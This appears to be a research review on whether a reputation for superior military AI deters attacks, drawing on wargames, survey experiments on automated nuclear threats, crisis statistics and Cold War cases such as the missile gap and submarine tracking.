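The experiment bears on whether a state should keep adversaries uncertain about its AI. In the first round, players who knew little about Purple's AI wanted more diplomatic contact and a mutual understanding of each side's capabilities. In the third, they argued that they should "escalate to de-escalate", using a stronger attack to make up for what they did not know. This is slight evidence against Sacks's suggestion that an adversary may hold back when facing weapons it cannot predict, and in favor of the openness he ultimately recommends.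 But Purple had already bombed the players' country by then, so they were deciding how hard to fight back. A government deciding whether to start a war might respond to the same uncertainty more cautiously.

Jensen and his colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that differences in age, gender or type of experience may have affected the results. They also note that experts are often wrong, and they would like to include the general public and more players from outside the United States. They suggest that future games include rivals with no AI and rivals with more AI. Such games would come much closer to testing the claim about superiority.

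### A nuclear threat that a machine would carry out

Sacks's imagined naval blockade would deter because its machines could not be frightened into backing down. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea for nuclear weapons. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

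In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would make it, with Russian AI launching automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether they wanted Britain to cross it.

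Schwartz and Horowitz first presented the scenario to 800 British citizens in September 2023. Participants who read about the automated threat thought nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points more likely than did those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. Still, more than 40 percent of each group supported crossing it.

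The statement that a computer would make the final decision may have had a particularly strong effect, since a real system might let humans override it. In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens, leaving out that statement and the matching one about Putin. Participants again found the automated threat more believable. They also seemed less willing to cross the line, but this difference was not statistically significant.

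In October 2024, they surveyed 117 British Members of Parliament. Because the sample was so small, each MP read both versions, in random order. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), reports that the MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 38.5 percent if Putin would decide and 39.1 percent if a machine would. Despite these nearly identical estimates, support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a net difference of about ten MPs.

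| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More believable | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No |
| Less support for crossing the line | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Greater fear of an accidental launch | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No |

These results do not consistently support the theory that automation makes people back down by making a threat more believable. In the second public sample, belief in the threat rose without a clear change in willingness to back down, while among the MPs, willingness to back down rose without any change in belief.

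Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' responses. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and therefore more worried about the worst case. Or they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to cite as an excuse for backing down. The experiment tested neither explanation. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" and note that many participants' views did not change.

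Among the MPs, making the nuclear threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. On a seven-point scale, their opposition to crossing the line was 0.39 points higher when Putin explicitly threatened nuclear use under his own control than when he gave a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. It rose by another 0.18 points when he automated the threat.

Russia's explicit nuclear threats also made the British public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for much higher defense spending. Automation did not significantly change either effect. A threat that succeeds in a crisis may therefore still encourage the other side to arm.

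None of this is evidence that better AI deters. The participants learned that Putin had limited his own ability to back down, but not whether Russia's AI was better than Britain's or any good at all. He could have limited himself in this way with much simpler technology. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the leadership, it would pass authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

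Bad AI might even be more useful than good AI for making an adversary back down. The public thought an accidental launch was more likely when a machine was in charge, and fear of an accident gives people another reason to back down. But a state that wants a reputation for excellent AI would want its rivals to believe that its systems make few mistakes.

The scenario also assumes that the threat is genuine. As with the blockade, a real government would struggle to prove this, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that it would be very unlikely to share the source code. In this scenario, AI benefited the invader by discouraging other countries from defending its victim.

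### How people react to a rival's AI

Polling offers some evidence for the prediction that a rival will respond by arming. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for the US military, and 48 percent opposed it. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first. The share who strongly supported the weapons rose by 13 points to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to compete for the lead.

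A plurality opposed developing these weapons, but a majority supported it if other countries were already doing so. If the Chinese public reacts similarly to American weapons, Chinese leaders would find it easier to justify a build-up. However, Gallup asked about other countries building the weapons first rather than building better ones, and about developing weapons rather than using them. Someone who wants their country to catch up may still think that attacking a stronger rival would be foolish.

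There is less evidence from countries that the United States wants to deter. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, used a survey to examine Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention. Robotic technology had no significant effect on that support, while moral arguments appeared to have the most influence. The dissertation also models a confrontation between two major powers over a third country, in which robotic weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances, reducing its economic costs and increasing the political benefits of fighting. It recommends that the United States counter this with technology that improves its own chances of winning and makes mobilization cheaper. This recommendation supports competing for better systems, but it is based on the model, not the survey of Russians.

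*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with US national security experts. When a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, the experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were responsible. In Lin-Greenberg's drone wargame, players had responded more mildly when the United States lost a machine instead of a crew. Automation may therefore lead to a milder response when a country loses a drone, but a harsher one when a machine kills its soldiers.

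Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analyzed the intelligence than when humans had. If Chinese officials share this distrust, China's own AI might make them more cautious, whatever they think of American AI. But the participants were Americans judging American analysis, and leaders may trust AI more as they gain experience with it.

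Christopher Whyte, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, studied hesitation directly. The university's Wilder School describes a simulation in which almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia dealt with a foreign government's interference in an election. Some faced human hackers, some faced hackers who had help from AI, and some faced a "strategic" AI program that directed the operation.

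The professionals who faced the AI-directed attack doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence. Those in the other two groups, where AI did not seem to be in charge, generally acted as their training prescribed. This difference matters for a military that wants to impress rivals with AI, because much of its AI will assist human officers where rivals can't see it.

Whyte's participants were defending against an attack already under way, so their hesitation would have helped the attacker. A government planning an attack might hesitate in the same way if it believed an AI would direct the defense, and that hesitation would help keep the peace. Whyte did not test this. He also varied only how large a part the AI played, not how good it was.

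*Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) reports an exception. Participants who thought AI could fully replace their profession were the least restrained when they faced it. They acted rashly, without hesitating, and took risks that their training warned against. Education did little to moderate them. This result is a reason to doubt that being more impressed by a rival's AI always makes people more cautious. However, the group was small, and Whyte did not assign beliefs at random, so something else about these participants may explain their behavior.

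Another article by Whyte, *Bolts from the blue*, compared decisions made without AI, with AI as an aid, and with AI that had authority to decide. According to the VCU Wilder School's summary, military and policy professionals again hesitated and wanted more intelligence when AI was in charge. Whyte concludes that familiarity alone will not remove the hesitation, because people are also unsure who is in command and who bears moral responsibility.

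### Wargames with autonomous weapons and an AI council

Wargames let players respond to each other over several moves, which a survey cannot do. But organizers often run a game only once or twice, and each move affects everything after it, so an outcome could be due to AI, to one forceful player or to luck. Wargames' main use here is to suggest what a proper test should look for.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and their colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems. Players signaled resolve by changing how much freedom they gave their machines. The speed of the machines also led to unintended escalation. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

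These findings suggest that AI could help a state show resolve as well as capability. They also illustrate a risk, because a player who gives machines more freedom in order to look determined has less control over what happens next. RAND calls the work exploratory, and the game did not compare a side with better AI against one with worse AI.

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game about Taiwan that George Mason University held in December 2023. In the scenario, an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait in 2026, and Chinese forces block the ships that come to help it. Two versions of a senior White House committee managed the crisis separately. People made up one committee, and OpenAI's GPT-4, with no special training, played every member of the other. A team of staff from the university's National Security Institute played China and responded to each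 committee in turn.

The human committee threatened force, imposed broad sanctions, launched cyberattacks and sent escorts through the strait. GPT-4 favored high-level diplomacy and defensive measures. The China team backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, in preparation for invading Taiwan itself.

Jaffer and Jones think the humans' aggressive signals made the difference. The human committee had decided not to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, because it thought they could not be held. But it also chose to escort shipping and warned that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. The China team reacted to these signals, which suggested more resolve than the committee actually had to fight for the islands.

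This does not show that an AI-led government invites attack. Each committee played the crisis once, and the organizers had no robust control group. The China team consisted of Americans and was not fully separated from the rest of the game, since some conversations took place during the human committee's meetings. GPT-4 also did not answer some questions, and the human players suspected that built-in safety restrictions had made it cautious. Newer models might behave quite differently.

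The game does illustrate how AI could make a state appear more capable but less resolved. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States relied on AI that gave excellent but cautious advice, they might respect American targeting and still expect Washington to avoid a fight. A researcher studying whether better AI deters would have to separate perceived capability from perceived resolve.

### The missing experiment

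No published experiment appears to have varied which side has better AI and then measured whether the other side attacks. Existing studies vary something else or measure a different outcome:

- Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, looked at how AI-enabled vehicles would perform in small battles between American and Russian units. They studied who would fight better, not whether a government would avoid the fight.
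- The Carnegie Endowment (2024) held an exercise about a blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI adviser. It noted that the effects might be greater if adversaries had similar technology, but did not test this.
- League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used AI systems as the players in a crisis between two nuclear powers. They shifted the nuclear balance toward one side, and the players still avoided escalation. They did not shift the balance in AI.
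- *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an informal test with 42 people, about half of whom first imagined a sudden Chinese breakthrough in AI. They then estimated the chances of cooperation between the United States and China, so the test says nothing about whether they would have attacked.

A better test would put participants in the position of the potential attacker. They would advise a government that wants to seize an island and has to decide whether to invade this year. Every participant would read the same facts about ships, missiles, allies, nuclear weapons and the value of the island. Chance would determine which of these descriptions of the defender's AI they read:

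| Defender's AI | What it would test | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| About as good as the attacker's | The baseline | None by itself |
| Clearly better now | Whether an existing lead deters | Fewer invasions than at the baseline |
| Level now, but likely to be far better in five years | Whether an expected lead provokes a preventive attack | No more invasions than at the baseline |
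| Clearly worse | Whether falling behind invites attack | More invasions than at the baseline |
| Unknown | Whether mystery deters or provokes | None by itself, since the claim concerns a believed lead |

The briefing should describe what the defender's AI has done, such as finding hidden missile launchers in exercises, without stating how it would affect the war. If researchers told participants that the defender's superior AI had reduced their chance of winning from 55 to 35 percent, the experiment would only test whether people avoid wars they expect to lose. It should also test whether participants who believe the defender has better AI expect it to change the outcome.

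Before making their decision, participants should say whose AI they think is better and estimate how likely they are to win and how likely the defender is to fight. If the defender's AI lead fails to deter them, these answers would help researchers identify which condition for deterrence was missing.

Participants should have more options than attacking or doing nothing. They might postpone the invasion, build more missiles, disperse forces, sabotage the defender's data centers or open talks. If they had only two options, researchers could mistake a postponed invasion for an abandoned one.

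Researchers should also vary how likely the attacker would be to win without AI. One scenario could make the invasion look hopeless, another evenly balanced and a third easy. If the simple model of an attacker's decision is right, AI should affect decisions most in the balanced case. A study that tested only the hopeless case or only the easy one might wrongly conclude that an AI lead never matters.

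It would also help to include a defender whose advantage is in submarines or missiles rather than AI. If both advantages deter equally well, the effect comes from military strength in general, and money should go wherever it buys the most strength. If AI deters less than an advantage that participants consider equally large, they probably trust it less or find it harder to picture.

Such an experiment would need many more people than the CSIS games. Suppose that 40 percent of participants would invade when the two sides' AI is about equal. Researchers would need about 80 people for each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 20 percent, and about 360 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 30 percent. With 360 people each, five descriptions would require about 1,800 people, and adding scenarios with different odds or advantages in other weapons would require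 more.

Researchers can easily recruit samples of that size from the public, but not from officials. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz cite Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired comparisons, in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time. A public sample is therefore a reasonable place to start. But the British MPs differed from the public on whether automation made a threat believable, so researchers would still need to repeat the experiment with people closer to decisions about war.

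The participants' nationality is a harder problem. Almost all of them were Americans or Europeans, while the claim about deterrence mostly concerns leaders in Beijing and Moscow. Chinese officers are unlikely to give foreign researchers candid answers about an invasion. Retired officers and civilian strategists in several Asian countries would be easier to reach, and a fictional conflict would make answering less risky for them. Researchers could then check whether the effect of an AI lead differs much between countries. If it does, results from American players would be a poor guide to how China would react.

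## Statistical studies of military superiority and reputation in past crises

Political scientists have compiled lists of hundreds of past crises to learn when threats work. Unlike the experiments, these crises had real stakes, since a country could lose a war. The main lists end before armies had modern AI, but they include many confrontations in which one side was much stronger or had recently won a war.

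### How researchers count deterrence

To find out whether stronger defenders deter better, researchers list every crisis of a certain type, record how each one ended, and measure factors that might have affected the outcome, such as troop numbers, alliances and nuclear weapons. They then use a regression to estimate how the chance that deterrence succeeds changes with each factor when the others stay the same.

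Much of this work uses a list of crises from *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, by the political scientists Huth and Russett. The list began with 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 and later grew to 58 from 1885 to 1983. All involve immediate deterrence, in which a challenger threatens a third country and a defender responds with a threat of its own. By Huth and Russett's count, deterrence succeeded in 34 of the 58 crises, meaning that the challenger did not then attack.

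Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same history and accepted only ten cases, with at most two successes. Fearon (2002) explains in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that the two teams agreed on the definition but disagreed on what evidence to require. Huth and Russett relied on visible behavior, such as statements and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted proof that the challenger seriously meant to attack and the defender to resist. If Chinese ships surrounded Taiwan and left after a US warning, Huth and Russett might count a success, but Lebow and Stein would ask whether Beijing had ever meant to invade.

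Classifying each crisis as only a success or a failure can also hide the effect of military power. *Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence* treats compromise as a separate outcome in crises from 1895 to 1985 and finds that it is the only outcome strongly linked to the balance of power.

### Forces on the spot and long-run strength

Huth compared the military strength of the defender and the country it protected with that of the challenger over three time spans. Signorino and Tarar (2006) later reanalyzed the 58 crises in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, using a model in which the attacker considers how likely the defender is to fight.

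| Balance | What it counts | Huth's result | Signorino and Tarar's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Ground troops at the front or able to get there at once | Helps deterrence | Helps most |
| Short-term | Standing ground and air forces and first-line reserves | Helps deterrence | Helps, but less |
| Long-term | Military personnel and spending, multiplied by industry and population | No clear effect | A stronger defender goes with a *greater* willingness to attack |

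Huth expected this pattern because attackers usually hope for a quick victory and want to avoid a war of attrition. In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, he concludes that deterrence is more likely to succeed when the defender can deny the attacker a quick and decisive win.

Signorino and Tarar estimate how much military strength the defender's side needs to deter an attack with high probability. When almost everything else favors the attacker, it needs nearly twice as many troops on the spot as the attacker, or more than three times as many mobilizable forces. When the situation is more favorable to the defender, it needs only slightly more troops on the spot than the attacker, or about one and a half times as many mobilizable forces.

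They also find that strengthening a weak defender can make war more likely. In their model, a defender's side with half the attacker's forces gives in when attacked, so the probability of war is only 2 percent. With three-quarters of the attacker's forces and somewhat closer ties between the defender and the country it protects, the defender fights but the attacker still isn't deterred, and the probability rises to 96 percent. When the defender's side has 25 percent more forces than the attacker and the ties are closer still, the probability falls to 24 percent. A modest advantage in AI could also make war more likely if it encouraged a defender to resist without deterring the attacker.

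These percentages are much less certain than they look. The model has 21 coefficients estimated from only 58 crises, so it is not very surprising that it "predicts" 96 percent of the attackers' decisions correctly.

Signorino and Tarar suggest that the long-term result reflects a preventive motive, since a defender with large industrial resources but modest forces will be harder to beat later. They cite German fears of Russia's growth before 1914. But they admit the result could also come from how crises get onto the list.

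### Crises that never began

A list of past crises may leave out a reputation's successes, because a government deterred from making a threat never starts a crisis. Suppose 100 governments would each like to take something from a neighbor. If the neighbor is an ordinary defender, 60 make a threat and 30 go on to attack. If it is famous for its AI, only ten make a threat, but they are so determined that eight attack. The reputation has prevented 22 attacks, yet in a list of crises deterrence would appear to succeed half the time for the ordinary defender and only 20 percent of the time for the famous one.

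This selection effect can also make strength look more useful than it is. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, argues that weak states seldom challenge a strong state over something it obviously cares about, and instead probe where its interest is doubtful and withdraw if it objects. In Huth and Russett's list, deterrence succeeded in 18 of the 20 crises in which a minor power challenged a major one, compared with 16 of the other 38 (the article misprints 38 as 34). Fearon finds it implausible that minor powers kept overlooking their opponents' superior forces until the opponents responded.

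The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. After 1945, defenders that had them succeeded in 12 of 15 crises, and defenders without them in two of nine. A nuclear threat could have persuaded the challenger in at most two of the 15. But only one of the nuclear-armed defenders shared a border with the country it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others. Fearon concludes that nuclear weapons had most of their effect before the crises began, by leading challengers to choose less important issues.

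To study general deterrence, researchers have to include years without disputes. In *General Deterrence between Enduring Rivals*, Huth and Russett proposed doing this by asking when long-standing rivals start disputes. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) covers far more countries, with data on 2,332 militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo find that the more unequal two countries are in population, industry and military strength, the less likely a new dispute between them is. The effect is no longer statistically significant when they compare each pair of countries only with itself over time. This second comparison is closer to the AI question of whether China would behave differently toward the United States if the American lead grew. Even a clear effect would be ambiguous evidence of deterrence, since a weaker country may avoid disputes by giving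 the stronger one what it wants.

### The dispute over nuclear superiority

Nuclear crises allow researchers to study superiority in one kind of weapon. Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined 52 pairs of states in such crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimates that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. However, the 52 pairs come from only 20 crises (South Asian Voices), so they provide much less independent evidence than 52 separate crises would.

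Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states.

Critics have since reanalyzed both sets of data. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, find that Kroenig's result disappears under other reasonable ways of coding the crises and modeling the outcomes. Good Authority's *Why Nuclear Superiority Matters for Compellence* reanalyzes Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. It accepts that nuclear states did not do significantly better than non-nuclear challengers, who succeeded in 16 of 69 attempts after 1945, but finds that the nuclear balance between the two sides mattered a great deal. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes such disagreements to differences among the crises, which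 make the results sensitive to the cases and methods a researcher chooses.

Success rates are also a poor measure of bargaining power, because strong states may ask for more. In an example from the political science blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90 percent of what is in dispute and weak states demand 30 percent. Both groups succeed half the time, but the strong states gain 45 percent on average and the weak ones 15 percent.

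Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both camps neglect selection effects. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, they find that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30 percent of the time. They expect the nuclear balance to matter when the target had not taken it into account before the crisis began. If that is right, an AI lead that everyone already knows about would have little further effect once a crisis starts, while an unexpected capability might have more.

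Most of this dispute concerns compellence, and deterrence may work differently. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, accuse believers in superiority of confusing the two. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons may deter. They argue that nuclear compellence fails because the weapons are useless for seizing territory and using them as punishment would do too much harm to the state that used them. Neither is true of drones or cyberattacks, so their result is weak evidence against AI even as a tool of compellence.

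### Why moving forces makes threats more effective

When a government mobilizes troops in a crisis, adversaries might believe its threats because retreating would now be embarrassing, which political scientists call tying one's hands. The troops might also improve its chances in a war. Post and Sechser compare these explanations in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, using new data on coercive threats. They find that mobilization makes compellent threats more effective, probably because it changes the local balance of power. Post's 2014 master's thesis, *Strength in Signals*, had attributed the effect to hand-tying, so the answer depends partly on the data and the tests.

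*The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a study of American presidents' compellent threats and mobilizations since 1970, also casts doubt on theories of hand-tying. Poast and Reiter object to tripwires as deterrents on the same basis. In *The Truth About Tripwires*, they argue that a substantial American force prevented a North Korean attack in 1949 and that a much smaller one failed to prevent an attack in 1950.

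This gives a state with better AI more reason to deploy systems that could affect the battle than to make threats that would be embarrassing to abandon. Unlike a speech about AI dominance, a squadron of capable drones on a Japanese island changes what an invasion fleet would face.

### The dispute over reputation

During the Cold War, American leaders often fought in one place to preserve their credibility in another. Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubt that this works. Mercer argues that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute this to circumstances rather than to a lack of resolve, so a reputation for weakness doesn't form. Press studied decisions by Nazi leaders in the 1930s and by American officials in the Cold War. He found that these decision-makers predicted an opponent's behavior from its current power and interests rather than from whether it had backed down before.

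Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo answer that Press looked too late, because by the time a crisis begins, leaders have already factored an opponent's record into their view of its interests and talk about the latest news instead. For example, before invading the Falkland Islands in 1982, Argentine officials inferred from Britain's earlier retreats that it would not fight. They had no need to repeat the argument once the invasion was under way.

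They therefore tested whether a country's record affects how often others challenge it. A country gets a bad record if it yields in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it uses force and achieves its full aims. Either record fades over ten years. Their main results are:

- A country that yielded last year is more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that has not yielded in ten years.
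- Countries that had no part in the earlier dispute also react. The increase in challenges from them is about 60 percent.
- Yielding over territory makes a new territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely. Yielding over other issues has a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and it is not statistically significant.
- A country with no victory in the past ten years is 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that won last year.

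The data cannot show that yielding itself caused the later challenges, because the trouble that led a country to yield may also have attracted challengers. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo control for material strength, past involvement in disputes and several other factors, but no study can measure everything a rival sees. The challenges also range from threats and border violations to war, so a country that faces twice as many challenges does not necessarily fight twice as many wars.

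A skeptic replying in War on the Rocks conceded that a country's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. Fighting can even damage a reputation for resolve. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a dissertation that combines survey experiments, statistics and historical cases, concludes that foreign governments may see a country as less resolved if it shows signs of war-weariness.

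### A reputation for fighting well

Nearly all of this research is about resolve, while a reputation for better AI is about capability. The result on past victories comes closest to addressing capability. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo acknowledge that a victory may show that a country is strong, resolved, or both. Their control for material strength covers population, industry and military resources, but not how well an army fights. A reputation for military skill may therefore explain some of the protection that a recent victory seems to provide. The data set can't show how much, because it records who won but not whether the winner's courage or its weapons impressed foreign observers.

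Montgomery (2021) discusses the reputation for strength in *Credibility Controversies*, noting that even scholars who think past behavior reveals little about resolve accept that past performance can influence estimates of power. Press's skepticism is therefore compatible with the claim about AI, because if leaders judge their opponents by current power, a belief that AI has increased that power should matter to them.

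Montgomery examines the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Many scholars expected it to do little harm to American credibility, partly because fighting insurgents is so different from fighting China. He was less sure, because the United States had failed to beat a much weaker enemy and its officials often cite combat experience, much of it gained in Afghanistan, as an advantage over China. They cannot easily claim that experience as proof of skill while dismissing the failure as irrelevant. A state that advertised its AI's performance against a militia would likewise find it hard to dismiss the AI's failures there as irrelevant to a major war.

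He also argues that when others doubt a government's strength, it usually responds with measures suited to doubts about its resolve, such as public statements, arms sales and visits by warships. He recommends showing strength through successful operations relevant to the commitment in question, exercises that simulate those operations, experiments with new technology, and the selective release of secrets. He would sometimes give up a future wartime advantage for more deterrence now. The argument is plausible, but he offers no data on whether such demonstrations have reduced attacks.

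### Whether an AI lead resembles long-run strength

A national lead in AI consists largely of research laboratories, chips, data centers and skilled people. Like the steel production and urban population in Huth's long-term balance, these are resources that a country can turn into military power later. If an AI lead works the same way, it should do little to stop an attack in a crisis and might even encourage one. AI already in the drones, sensors and headquarters around Taiwan is more like the immediate balance, which has much stronger evidence of deterring attacks.

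Whether a laboratory lead in AI is comparable to steelworks depends on how fast a state can turn that lead into military capability. A state needs years to turn steelworks into an army. If a government can field a new model's military capabilities within weeks, as Anthropic expects, a laboratory lead would be closer to a reserve force that can mobilize before the fighting starts. If the Pentagon takes years, steelworks are the better comparison.

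The immediate balance is also an imperfect guide because it counts ground troops without accounting for their quality. Suppose the defender's side has 80 soldiers present for every 100 attackers, and the attacker believes that AI makes each defender worth one and a half soldiers. The attacker would then see the defenders as equivalent to 120 soldiers against its own 100. By Signorino and Tarar's estimates, that would be enough to deter when other conditions are fairly favorable, but far too little when they are not. The ratio in Huth's data would still be 0.8. Huth's data also omit the ships and missiles that would decide much of a war over Taiwan.

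Sending AI-enabled weapons to a threatened partner may be a mixed signal. Signorino and Tarar find that attackers were less eager for war when the defender had supplied more of the threatened country's weapons, but those defenders were also less likely to fight. Fearon suspects that some governments send arms as an easier alternative to a serious commitment. A large shipment of autonomous drones to Taiwan could make an invasion look harder and American intervention less likely.

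Researchers will have to wait a long time for enough new crises to test whether a reputation for better military AI deters attacks. Challengers attacked in 24 of Huth and Russett's 58 cases, or 41 percent. As in the proposed experiment, detecting a fall to about 20 percent would take roughly 80 crises in which the defender had a recognized AI lead and 80 in which it did not. At the historical rate of 58 crises in 98 years, collecting them would take about 270 years. Researchers could learn faster by studying rival states in quiet years as well as in crises, but they would need a yearly measure of how good each government believed the other's military AI was.

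## Earlier reputations for superior military technology

A statistical test of whether a reputation for better military AI deters adversaries would need centuries of new crises, but a single past rivalry can provide some evidence if historians can read what its leaders wrote at the time. Several times since 1945, a government has believed that its rival led in an important military technology. It could then refrain from an attack it would otherwise have made, spend money on countermeasures, negotiate, or imitate the technology. Only the first response is deterrence, but admirers of a famous weapon tend to credit it with deterrence in all four cases. For example, a country that doubles its air defenses in response to a new bomber may never have considered attacking.

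### Sputnik and the missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev later boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But in 1961 the Soviet Union still had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready to fire. Mahnken recounts a similar deception at the 1955 Aviation Day parade, where the Soviet air force flew its few M-4 Bison bombers past the crowd in a way that made the fleet look much larger.

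Many Americans believed Khrushchev, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". People who worked with secret intelligence had more reason for doubt. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an earlier article by Green and Long on American efforts to find Soviet nuclear forces, describes how photographs from the U-2 spy plane ended the fear of a bomber gap and showed that Moscow was not rushing to build missiles. Corona satellites, which began photographing the whole Soviet Union in the summer of 1960, settled the argument about missiles. Andrew Marshall, an analyst at RAND, concluded that year that Soviet bombers were "sitting ducks", because crews needed six to eight hours to load them. Most of his colleagues still assumed that the Soviets had hidden and protected their bases well. A reputation can therefore be strong among a country's voters and strategists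 even when the few people who have seen the secret intelligence doubt it.

The United States responded to Soviet boasting by building up its nuclear forces. It kept a third of its bombers on alert, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. The boasting helped start this build-up but doesn't fully explain it, since Kennedy approved much of the force after his intelligence agencies had dismissed the missile gap. He had campaign promises to keep, and the Air Force wanted even more missiles.

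Khrushchev gained little from the bluff. He demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, and Western governments agreed to talk but kept their troops there. There is no sign that Washington dropped a planned attack because of Sputnik. Kennedy eventually let Khrushchev know that the United States was ahead and knew it. Historians often list the American lead among Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, along with his wish to protect Fidel Castro's government. If they are right, a well-founded American reputation for superiority contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. That reputation may also have helped persuade Khrushchev to remove the missiles, although the United States had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

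Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how Soviet missile programs of the 1970s made Americans feel vulnerable and led the United States to launch another massive build-up. Each side assumed the worst about the other's weapons. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the Soviet high command interpreted fields of American missiles as first-strike weapons.

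### Hunting Soviet submarines

The supposed leader in the missile gap was bluffing, but the United States had a real lead in anti-submarine warfare and kept most of it secret. Its navy laid networks of underwater microphones, called SOSUS, to listen for Soviet submarines. At a certain depth, sound travels hundreds of miles through the ocean with little loss, so the navy could use the microphones to direct American submarines and aircraft to roughly the right area. Geography also helped, because early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range and the boats had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within reach of American targets. According to a passage quoted in IUSSCAA's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*, a Yankee-class submarine took 11 to 13 days to make the crossing, and Soviet boats were most vulnerable during this time. American submarines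 followed Soviet ones so closely that they collided at least three times in 1970.

Moscow could learn of the danger to its missile submarines from a spy ring inside the US Navy, which sold it secrets, and from American officials' public hints. CNA's *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concludes that official statements since 1970 would lead a reasonable analyst to expect American attacks on those submarines in a war. It adds that the Soviets might have expected such attacks anyway, because they would have done the same if they could.

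In the 1970s, the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. It kept them in "bastions", areas that its other ships and aircraft could protect. The missiles' longer range made this possible, but it would also have let the submarines scatter over much more of the ocean. Holmes attributes the choice to stay near home to better Western tracking and an old Soviet preference for defense. The American lead therefore probably contributed to the move.

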